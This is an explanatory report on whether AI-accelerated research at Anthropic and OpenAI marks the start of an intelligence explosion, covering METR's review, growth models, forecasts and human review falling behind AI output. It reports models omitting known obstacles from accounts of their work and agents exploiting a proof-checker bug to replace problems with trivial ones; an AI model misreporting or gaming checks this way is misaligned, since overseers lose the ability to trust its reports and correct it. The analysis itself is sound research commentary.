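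In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The company also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models were scoring too close to the maximum to show much further improvement.

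METR also read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

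In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Part of the dispute is about the baseline for "twice as fast". Benzinga's summary of the August report compares the current pace with what it would be today without AI. The threshold that Cotra describes compares it with the earlier pace, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the increase. On METR's central estimates, the current pace is about 2 times the earlier one, which meets the policy's threshold or comes very close, but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. The policy also uses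 the fastest sustained earlier rate, so the proper ratio would be lower if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the years METR used as a baseline.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in its S-1, the document it filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public, where it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On the day METR published, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against its policy.

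On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account by Tech Trenches, reports that he thinks AI cannot yet create the next model unaided but could soon. Anthropic also announced that for two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety work may go ahead. This adds a small delay to the self-improvement loop. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the wait and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

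### OpenAI's research intern and its "High" rating

OpenAI has made similar claims, based mostly on its own evidence. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

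The intern milestone describes which tasks a system can do, not how fast research progresses. An AI intern that completes a three-day task overnight saves a lot of time if the result is right and easy to check, but much less if a senior researcher needs two days to specify the task and find the mistakes.

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it released to the public with a rating of High for AI self-improvement. The rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI R&D. A sign of it would be either a superhuman research agent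 or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

High is a threshold for how much AI adds to researchers' labour, whereas Anthropic's factor of two refers to the overall pace of progress. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant without doubling how fast its models improve, if experiments or human decisions still limited progress. So OpenAI's rating doesn't imply that the company has reached Anthropic's threshold, and High is far below the fivefold pace in the definition of Critical.

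Mowshowitz describes the five tests behind the rating. OpenAI assigns two of them to an "initial stage" and three to a "secondary stage".

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
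| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained language model at a given task within fixed limits on time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a model on competition data, for comparison with reference solutions |

Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly to very helpful on a task. Some other scores fell, and he would have liked an explanation. GPT-6.2 Sol, a second model covered by the same card, did not reach High, though it is very close to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's own capabilities index. Several other tests show substantial differences between the two models. The index has too few data points for him to tell whether Astra is above OpenAI's previous trend.

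All five tests measure performance on single tasks, and OpenAI has to judge labour uplift from the results. The research debugging test is the most realistic, because it uses failures from the company's own work. None of the tests requires a model to decide which experiments are worth doing, and a computer can score the results of nearly all of them.

A research assistant also saves less time when its reports are unreliable, because researchers then have to verify results by hand. According to the card, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt later research, since such errors might look like ordinary work and pass both automatic checks and human review.

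## Does the measured speed-up show that an explosion has begun?

METR's central estimate for Anthropic describes a single increase in pace, while an intelligence explosion would need a long series of increases. If the old pace was 1, a one-time gain gives a pace of 2 this year and in each of the next two years. A temporary gain might give 2, then 1.5, then 1.2. A compounding loop might give 2, then 4, then 8. All three start at 2, and METR had only about a year of data from after the change.

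Repeated acceleration in later years would be evidence of a loop only if staff, chips, data and spending had grown no faster than before. If a company doubles its pace again by tripling its budget, the gain came from the extra spending, and the company may have to triple its budget once more to get the next one.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, mentions several other possible explanations for the doubling: a one-time jump, tests that models have nearly maxed out, tuning to the measure itself, or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on scored tasks. Such a shift could raise the pace even if total compute grew as before, but only for a while, because a company can move the same compute only once.

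A feedback loop can double the pace of progress and then stop accelerating it. In the growth model, a loop below the threshold multiplies the speed of software progress by 1/(1 − *r* · φ), where *r* is the returns to research and φ is how strongly better software raises research effort. AI made Anthropic's methods improve about 2.1 times as fast, according to the rough calculation from METR's figures. If the pace has settled there, *r* · φ is a little over 0.5. That is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues derived from staff estimates, and well below the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining loop. But φ probably rises as each model takes over more of the work, so a loop that was too weak in 2026 could become self-sustaining later.

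AI progress has also sped up before without leading to an explosion. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Benjamin Todd writes in his May 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Epoch dates the faster trend to early 2024. Epoch's public index has since climbed at a high but fairly steady rate.

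### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

On 6 November, the day after METR published, Cotra argued that a doubled pace is a much bigger change than it sounds. She works backwards from the models to the people who build them:

1. A model's capability depends on effective compute. Because this is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the growth rates of the two add.
2. Training compute has not sped up, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. If algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.
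3. Researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the Cobb–Douglas form, labour has to rise by the square of the increase, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Today's uplift must therefore be higher than the uplift that first doubled the pace, perhaps about 10.

An uplift of 10 means that researchers do all their work, not just coding, ten times as fast. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

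The fourth step implies that AI's help must keep growing just to sustain a faster pace. Suppose that before AI helped, research effort had to double every year to keep progress steady, and that new staff and chips supplied the doubling. At 2.5 times the pace, effort has to double 2.5 times a year. Staff and chips still supply one doubling, so AI must supply the other 1.5. Because labour makes up only half of effort, that takes three doublings of labour, which means the uplift would have to grow eightfold every year. Even a flat line at 2 would therefore mean that AI was becoming far more helpful. Estimates by Anthropic's researchers have risen at least that quickly, from a median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, as Todd reports, to an average of 12 for the best internal model in October.

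The reasoning is sound, but it magnifies any error in its starting number. The table shows the results of the second and third steps for different values of that number, if AI caused the entire speed-up.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

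METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, so the implied uplift could be from about 2 to 25. The row for 1.4 shows Ord's reading, which Rodriguez calls the strongest pushback she has seen. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the rest of the line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

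The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were just the part of METR's case that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a factor of around two. Anthropic has since come closer to METR's view. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its latest stock market filing that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on both the present pace and what it expects from its next models.

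Cotra finds it striking that her estimate of 10 is close to the staff's 12, but METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, so the match adds little support. Her conversion from labour uplift to the overall pace of AI progress has slightly better support. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a true fourfold labour uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, while Cotra's steps give 1.5 to 1.7. However, Greenblatt helped her with the modelling, so the two estimates are not independent.

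### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra then considers what happens if the process compounds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her conclusion that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

A series that Rodriguez gives shows how such a short timetable can arise. Anthropic made two years of progress in the year to October 2026. If the speed-up kept climbing, the next two years of progress might take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. That would be six years of progress by late summer 2027. Continued for ever, the series adds up to exactly one year:

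6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

This repeats Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule with a measured starting point, and it still assumes that each round takes half as long as the last. METR says that the speed-up itself may be increasing and that it can't rule out much faster progress within six months, but its data contain only one round of doubling.

The extrapolation also depends on several other conditions. METR's index has to reflect research ability, including the messy parts that no program can grade. Each gain in capability has to raise the uplift enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, which requires a feedback loop about twice as strong as the figures imply. Experiments and human decisions must not slow progress. The generation time must also fall sharply. In the third round of Rodriguez's series, two years of progress arrive in six weeks, which is less than the two months that Musk's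 company reportedly needs for the first stage of training one large model, so most of the gain would have to come from changes that don't require such a run.

Cotra herself uses the word "naively", and she presents the result as what follows *if* the acceleration compounds. Even on this timetable, nothing happens overnight for most of the year. During the six-week round, progress runs at 16 times its old speed, so a twelve-hour night brings about as much progress as eight days did before.

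### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist who predicted the boom in solar power, reached the opposite conclusion six weeks before METR's report. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That is a much larger gap than Cunningham and colleagues found. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, which published the essay, condenses his argument into four claims:

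- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process.
- AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should buy a smaller speed-up.
- Faster progress will therefore take exponentially more of other resources, such as computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

METR's report contradicts the claim that nothing has accelerated, at least for one company on tasks with clear answers. It doesn't rule out diminishing returns. METR saw no strong sign of them for the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

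New figures from inside OpenAI and Google have strengthened Naam's point about short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in November, he calculated that AI completes 80% of real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for tools that failed. Popular charts that convert capability scores into METR's time horizons give values 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

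A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days, so if real work improved at the same rate, it would be less than two years behind the charts. Naam thinks real work will fall further behind, because between June and October real task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the charts predicted.

OpenAI's own summary, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, is more hopeful. It estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers give to agents.

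These figures are consistent with a doubled pace, because an assistant can save a lot of time on a task it can't finish alone. But they are evidence against the idea that AI is close to running the loop without people, since an agent that completes a third of its day-long tasks could not keep a research programme going overnight unattended.

A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives a rough idea of how much coding agents help. The company asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who would give up 40 people out of 100 values 60 people with agents about as much as 100 without them, a factor of 1.7. The answer about computing power corresponds to a factor of 1.4. If labour and computing power matter equally, these answers imply that agents raise research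 effort by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3.

The survey does not refute the twelvefold estimate at Anthropic, because losing colleagues is not the same as having everyone work more slowly, and because Anthropic has different models and a different culture. But it does show that people can give much more modest answers when they have to say what they would give up.

The main ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.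 Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

### Garicano and Imas on the price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, according to Noahpinion, but they find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

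Research getting harder would not by itself stop a self-improvement loop, since it gets harder even in versions of the growth model in which growth explodes. Naam reports a more important finding, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration in the analysis, though how much of the rest came from AI is unclear. If the finding is right, the speed-up fails the test of whether progress would still accelerate if inputs grew at their old rate.

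METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster can also be true, because training is only part of a laboratory's spending. The rest goes to experiments, data, staff and, increasingly, running AI agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

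Companies buy more agent time as agents become more useful, so this spending could be part of the revenue loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and a sealed machine has no such loop.

### Why one index is steady while another accelerates

Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's internal one can show different trends without either being wrong, partly because the public trend follows the best model from any company. Suppose the leading company gains 15 points a year, and a rival that starts 10 points behind speeds up and gains 25. After a year the two are level, so the best score has risen by the usual 15 points even though the rival's own trend has become much steeper.

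Mythos fits this pattern. When Todd reviewed the evidence in May, outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's index it looked like six months of progress in two. A reader pointed out that both charts used the same data, because the outsiders had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to include OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos could therefore be well ahead of Anthropic's old trend while being exactly on the industry's.

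Catching up may not explain the whole change. Tadepalli used public data to check how much it could explain. Rodriguez says Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

The two indices probably also measure somewhat different things. Todd guesses that Anthropic's includes more programming and long tasks using tools, while advanced mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because programming skill matters more for starting a self-improvement loop. But programming is also where Anthropic's models are strongest, which makes its index a less neutral measure of general progress.

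Test scores can exaggerate progress, but they can also miss it, because a test can't measure ability beyond its hardest questions. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A second company, OpenAI, has now supplied a figure from its internal version of the capabilities index. That index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate for the whole frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far from double. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's report as richer in data than METR's, but the comparison with Epoch's estimate is crude because it sets one company's internal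 models against an industry-wide trend on another version of the index. Still, OpenAI uses AI agents heavily and has ample computing power, yet it shows only a small acceleration, so whatever happened at Anthropic has not happened everywhere.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

A steady index may give little warning of a sudden change. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument by comparing AI research with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, by his account, an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

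Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. In both fields, someone with enormous persistence who can connect ideas from neighbouring areas could make many discoveries. A machine can also check its answers and practise thousands of times in both, and wherever this is possible, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He expects automated researchers to work day and night at ten times human speed, so that each does about 50 times as much in a week as a person. They would also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than developers have today, which would ease the shortage of data that worries Reed and McIntyre.

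As with Go, the comparison is good for the parts of AI research that a program can score with little compute, but much weaker where a researcher has to train a large model to test an idea. The 50-fold figure also covers only thinking and typing, not results from experiments.

The jump in mathematics, like AlphaGo Zero's rise, came while people still ran the research. The jump makes it plausible that an automated researcher could arrive with little warning, but whether that researcher would set off an explosion depends on how much improvement its research yields.

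### What Hinton, Bengio and others claim about speed

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is about what would follow if AI R&D were fully automated. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They do not claim that one has begun. They write that productivity gains from AI "have not yet reached the threshold", though newer systems are probably approaching it.

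Their estimate of speed uses the returns to research, *r*. Ho and Whitfill found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

The simple growth model shows how close this is to the point where the calculation breaks down. With *r* above 1, the pace after a time *t* is

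1 / (1 − t/T)

times the starting pace, where *T* is the time at which the model reaches infinity. The pace doubles when half of *T* has passed and reaches ten when nine tenths has passed. If the tenfold pace arrives after 18 months, infinity comes at 20 months. Those last two months are shorter than many single training runs, so a minimum generation time would change the curve before then. The formula also has a bearing on the present. A doubled pace would mean that half the time to infinity had already gone, but only if the loop had been above the threshold from the start, which the authors deny.

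Their estimate counts time from full automation. Based on some tentative extrapolations, they think AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. They say one leading developer's computing power could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands.

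In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam disputes how much such numbers would achieve. He finds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps much less with the hardest ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. He admits that there are few experiments to go on. Chan and colleagues accept that extra researchers duplicate work, and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion. Neither side has observed a million agents doing research together, so they disagree mainly about how far to trust small experiments and old data.

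### Forecasts before and after METR's report

The scenario in *AI 2027*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarized as superintelligence by early 2028, can already be partly checked against actual progress. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't occur in the scenario until early 2027, so Rodriguez thinks actual progress may be a few months ahead of it. But Naam finds that the original scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that AI can complete alone.

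Both grades can be right. In the scenario, AI speeds up research mainly by doing it autonomously, but the first large gain came from AI working alongside people. The later stages depend on autonomy, which has lagged, so reaching the first stage early doesn't mean the rest will arrive early by the same amount.

Several forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. *Mother Jones* quotes Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, as saying that the explosion seems set for 2027 "after all". Rodriguez reports the new views of Greenblatt and Shlegeris, and Mowshowitz reports what Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. The table compares these forecasts with earlier ones, including Clark's in *Automating AI Research* (2026).

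| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence | By early 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | A model trains its successor from start to finish, perhaps first on a small scale | Possible within one or two years, but not in 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates research projects that last months | Mid-2028, on some extrapolations |
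| Todd | November 2026 | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Greenblatt | November 2026 | Superintelligence | A big update towards one to two years |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | AI companies build superintelligence | One chance in three within a year |

The dates are hard to compare because the events differ so much. A small model that trains its own successor would fulfil Clark's forecast but would be almost no evidence about Shlegeris's. "Acceleration" has no agreed threshold either. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about a rise of more than threefold in the rate of progress, enough to fit the previous three years of improvement into every year. Anthropic's doubled pace meets the company's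 own threshold but falls short of the survey's.

Greenblatt's change of mind carries some weight because he had said in advance what would cause it. In April, he tentatively expected AI to match human researchers at AI R&D in about five years, and wrote that he would cut this to about two and a half years if he came to believe in a fourfold labour uplift. He had also expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 than METR found, and now says he was seriously wrong. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

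The November forecasts are not fully independent, because the forecasters were largely responding to the same heavily redacted report. They also belong to a small community whose members comment on each other's drafts, as Greenblatt and Kokotajlo did on Cotra's post. Even in that community, according to Mother Jones, the prevailing view is that the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

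## How quickly could such a system pass beyond what people can understand?

People could lose track of what an AI is doing long before anyone would call it a superintelligence. They can fall behind in four ways, only some of which require the AI to have a higher quality of thought.

| How people fall behind | Example | Is speed alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much output to read | A system writes more code overnight than its overseers can read in a year | Yes |
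| Results they can check but not find | A correct proof that escaped mathematicians for decades | Sometimes. A fast search can reach what people would have found eventually, but some results need ideas people would never have |
| Results they cannot check | A plan whose success depends on events thirty years away | Partly. A fast system can write an argument too long to verify in time, but one that nobody could ever verify takes more than speed |
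| Goals or reasoning they cannot follow | A system that thinks in concepts no person has | No. This takes a better kind of thinking, or at least a different one |

A system's goals and reasoning can be hard to understand even when they aren't sophisticated. Nobody can read a goal directly from the billions of weights in even a mediocre network.

An AI system can write more than its overseers can read without improving itself. On the sealed eight-chip server from the earlier examples, 31 copies of a model each write 4,500 words a minute, or about 100 million words in total over a twelve-hour night. Someone who read 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need three and a half years to read them all. The overseers could ask the system for a summary, but they would then have to rely on its accuracy.

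### Review is already falling behind

Software companies have run into the reading problem with ordinary AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. These are code changes that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague has reviewed them. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

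The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

The share of changes that engineers had to undo or repair did not rise, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. But that share includes only the faults that somebody noticed, and people who have stopped reading closely will notice fewer. The study covers one company with unlimited access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them, so it can't establish the exact effect of AI. Still, review came under strain when output only doubled, and Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged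 code per engineer.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts couldn't understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says that people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier, but now have no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first one wrote. These are remarks by individuals, and nobody has measured how common this reliance on models is.

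People may also be losing the skill they need to check AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. On average, the help didn't save them much time.

Bodkin and his co-authors propose a remedy that resembles a thesis defence. An independent examiner picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on that research stops until they can. The examiner would not expect them to explain why a model behaves as it does, because the whole industry understands that poorly.

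### Why checking can be easier than finding

Overseers don't have to repeat a machine's work to check it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. For a 20-step proof with ten plausible choices at each step, a blind search faces 10^20 possible sequences, while a reader of the finished proof has 20 steps to check.

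Computers can even take over the reading of proofs. A mathematician, or an AI, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every statement has one exact meaning. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. People have to trust the kernel and make sure that the formal theorem means what they think it means, but they don't have to follow the proof. They could know that the theorem is true without knowing why, since the proof could be a million lines long and rest on ideas that nobody understands.

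In October 2026, OpenAI tested this arrangement on a large scale by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include formal proofs in Lean, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician who checked one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to check them all. A computer can check the formal proofs far faster, but someone still has to confirm that each formal theorem matches the claim in its manuscript.

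That step matters because a strong problem-solver will exploit any difference between what is claimed and what is tested. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they had failed to solve.

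Checking also loses its advantage in most work that has no proof checker:

- Testing a new training method can take a whole training run, which may cost more than having the idea did.
- A research programme may take ten years to show whether its direction was right. Checking each paper along the way doesn't reveal whether the whole programme was worth pursuing.
- Lean can confirm a theorem but not that the theorem was worth proving.
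- Advice on how to run a country or reform a company has no test that settles the matter, and experts disagree even about past cases.
- One example is enough to show that a program has a fault. To show that it has none, someone has to rule out every possible fault.

A self-improving machine also has to know whether its latest change was an improvement, which Genewein and colleagues call the "evaluation problem". Researchers don't yet know how to build a fast, reliable test of general ability that still works above the human level. Genewein and colleagues warn that without one, self-improvement may stall, or the system may get better only at exploiting flaws in its tests. So a machine may improve slowly at the work people find hardest to check, unless it has some way of judging that work that people lack.

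### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

In the boxing scenario, the system goes from ordinary human ability to surpassing the best humans in one night. AI has so far taken years or decades to make that progress, even in fields with quick and reliable tests.

| Field | Competent | At or near the best human level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: the program Mac Hack plays amateurs in tournaments | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 30 years |
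| Go | About 2009: programs reach the first expert grade for amateurs | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 7 years |
| Solving set problems in mathematics | 2023: GPT-4 does well in school examinations | 2026: AI solves problems that had defeated research mathematicians | about 3 years |

How long an AI takes to cross the range of human ability depends heavily on when the count starts. Go programs played like human beginners in the 1980s and took about thirty years to reach the level of the best players. AlphaGo Zero later covered the same range in less than two days, but that doesn't include the time people spent working out how to build it.

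These histories bear on Yudkowsky's old claim that people overestimate the differences in human intelligence because they compare themselves only with each other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he argues, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, since both have the same kind of brain. An AI that improved at a steady rate would therefore spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it very quickly.

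Chess shows that sharing a brain design doesn't keep people close together in every skill. The program Mac Hack had a rating of around 1,500 and Kasparov one of about 2,850. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as their opponent, so a gap of 1,350 points implies a ratio of more than 2,000 to one. Computers closed that gap at an average of 45 points a year, with no sudden leap at the end.

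Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that chess is one narrow skill, in which some people have trained since childhood and others hardly at all, while his claim is about general intelligence. Mathematics fits his claim better, because the AI systems involved were trained broadly rather than built for one game. But three years is about 2,200 times as long as a twelve-hour night, and throughout that time thousands of people were improving the systems and supplying them with chips and data.

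AI's recent progress in mathematics has been very fast. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between the two tests, and a correct solution is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. The corrections also show how hard it is for people to check work at this level, even when they wrote the questions.

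A nearly perfect score on FrontierMath makes a system look closer to doing mathematical research than it is. Every problem has a definite answer that a person already knew and a computer can check. Somebody else chose the question, made sure it had a solution and stated it precisely. Research mathematicians spend much of their careers on those tasks, sometimes for years without a result. The test leaves them out, so a system could solve every problem in it and still be unable to run a research programme.

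### How far above people could a system get?

Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if it could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so at least ten times faster. It would have to match well over 100,000 years of human work in at most one year. In the earlier example, a laboratory's 39,000 copies did about 3,200 years of thinking a day, so they would pass 100,000 years in about a month. Today's systems therefore fall short of this standard for some reason other than the amount of thinking they can do.

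They see no reason for AI to level off near human ability, at least if large groups of systems count, but they also list limits that would constrain any intelligence. Nothing can travel faster than light. Building things takes time, and so do experiments on living creatures or economies that nobody can simulate accurately. Measurements are never complete, and some problems need more computation than any computer could perform.

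These limits do little to stop a system from surpassing people. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games to search, but programs that approximate perfect play can beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues conclude that such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

Another possible limit, which would matter more for human understanding, is an "abstraction barrier". Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, proposes that such a barrier would keep AI trained on human writing within concepts that people have already formed. The report describes a thought experiment in which a modern language model is trained only on text from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or any idea of universal gravitation.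 On this view, benchmark scores are rising fast because AI is mastering what people already know how to state and verify, and progress beyond that could be much slower.

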